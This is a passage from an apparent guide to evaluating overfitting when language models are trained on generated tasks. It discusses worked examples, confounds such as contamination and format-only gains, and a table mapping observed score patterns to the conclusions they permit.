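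Model A shows no sign of overfitting. Its score on real tasks never falls, and training on more task families or on real tasks would have raised it by at most two points. The format-only run accounts for 25 of the 40 points gained on generated tasks, so the gap between gains on generated and real tasks is wide mostly because the untrained model formatted its answers incorrectly. A developer who wants better results on real tasks should probably start with a stronger model.

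Model B has overfitted to the generator as a whole. It gained 14 points on real tasks by step 200 and then lost eight of them, a drop of about four standard errors, while its score on generated tasks kept rising. A broader set of task families would have prevented most of the loss. The memorisation test does not detect this overfitting, because B does almost as well on new generated tasks as on its training tasks. The developer should widen the generator or stop training earlier, using a separate set of real tasks to choose the stopping point.

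### When a small gap misleads

A small gap doesn't rule out overfitting. The model may have learned little, as in the Procgen games where agents played badly on both sets of levels. Small gains on both sets of tasks would show this.

Contamination can also close a gap by raising the score on real tasks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards. Whatever the cause, the same gain after training on tasks from a useless generator would have looked like excellent transfer. Retesting on tasks newer than the model is the best protection.

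Finally, the real tasks may be easier than the generated ones. Suppose a model scores 60% on both, but reference models that score 60% on the generated tasks average 75% on the real ones. The level gap is zero, but the model is 15 points below its predicted score, so evaluators should still run the other controls.

### What each pattern allows one to conclude

| Observed pattern | Permitted conclusion |
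|---|---|
| A wide level gap after training, with no other measurements | The generated score is a poor guide to the real one, for unknown reasons |
| An equally wide gap before training | Training did not create the gap, unless a score near 0% or 100% hides a change |
| The generated score rises and the real score stays flat | No measurable benefit carried over, but there is no evidence of harm |
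| The generated score rises and the real score falls over several checkpoints | Overfitting is the likeliest cause, once chance, turn limits and general damage are ruled out |
| The score on training tasks is well above the score on new tasks from the same generator | The model has memorised particular tasks |
| More families at equal compute raise the real score | The narrower set held the model back, through bad habits or a poorer range of difficulty |
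| Equal training on real tasks gives about the same real score | Using generated tasks cost little, however wide the gap |
| Equal training on real tasks gives a much higher real score | The generated tasks left out useful knowledge or taught bad habits |
| Random or format-only rewards reproduce most of the real gain | Most of that gain did not come from learning to solve the generated tasks |
| The real score is well below the one predicted from other models | The generated score overstates the model's ability on real tasks, and the cause needs another control |
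| A small gap with little gain on either set | The model learned little, so the gap says nothing about transfer |
| A small gap on real tasks older than the model | Transfer may be good, or the model may remember the tasks |
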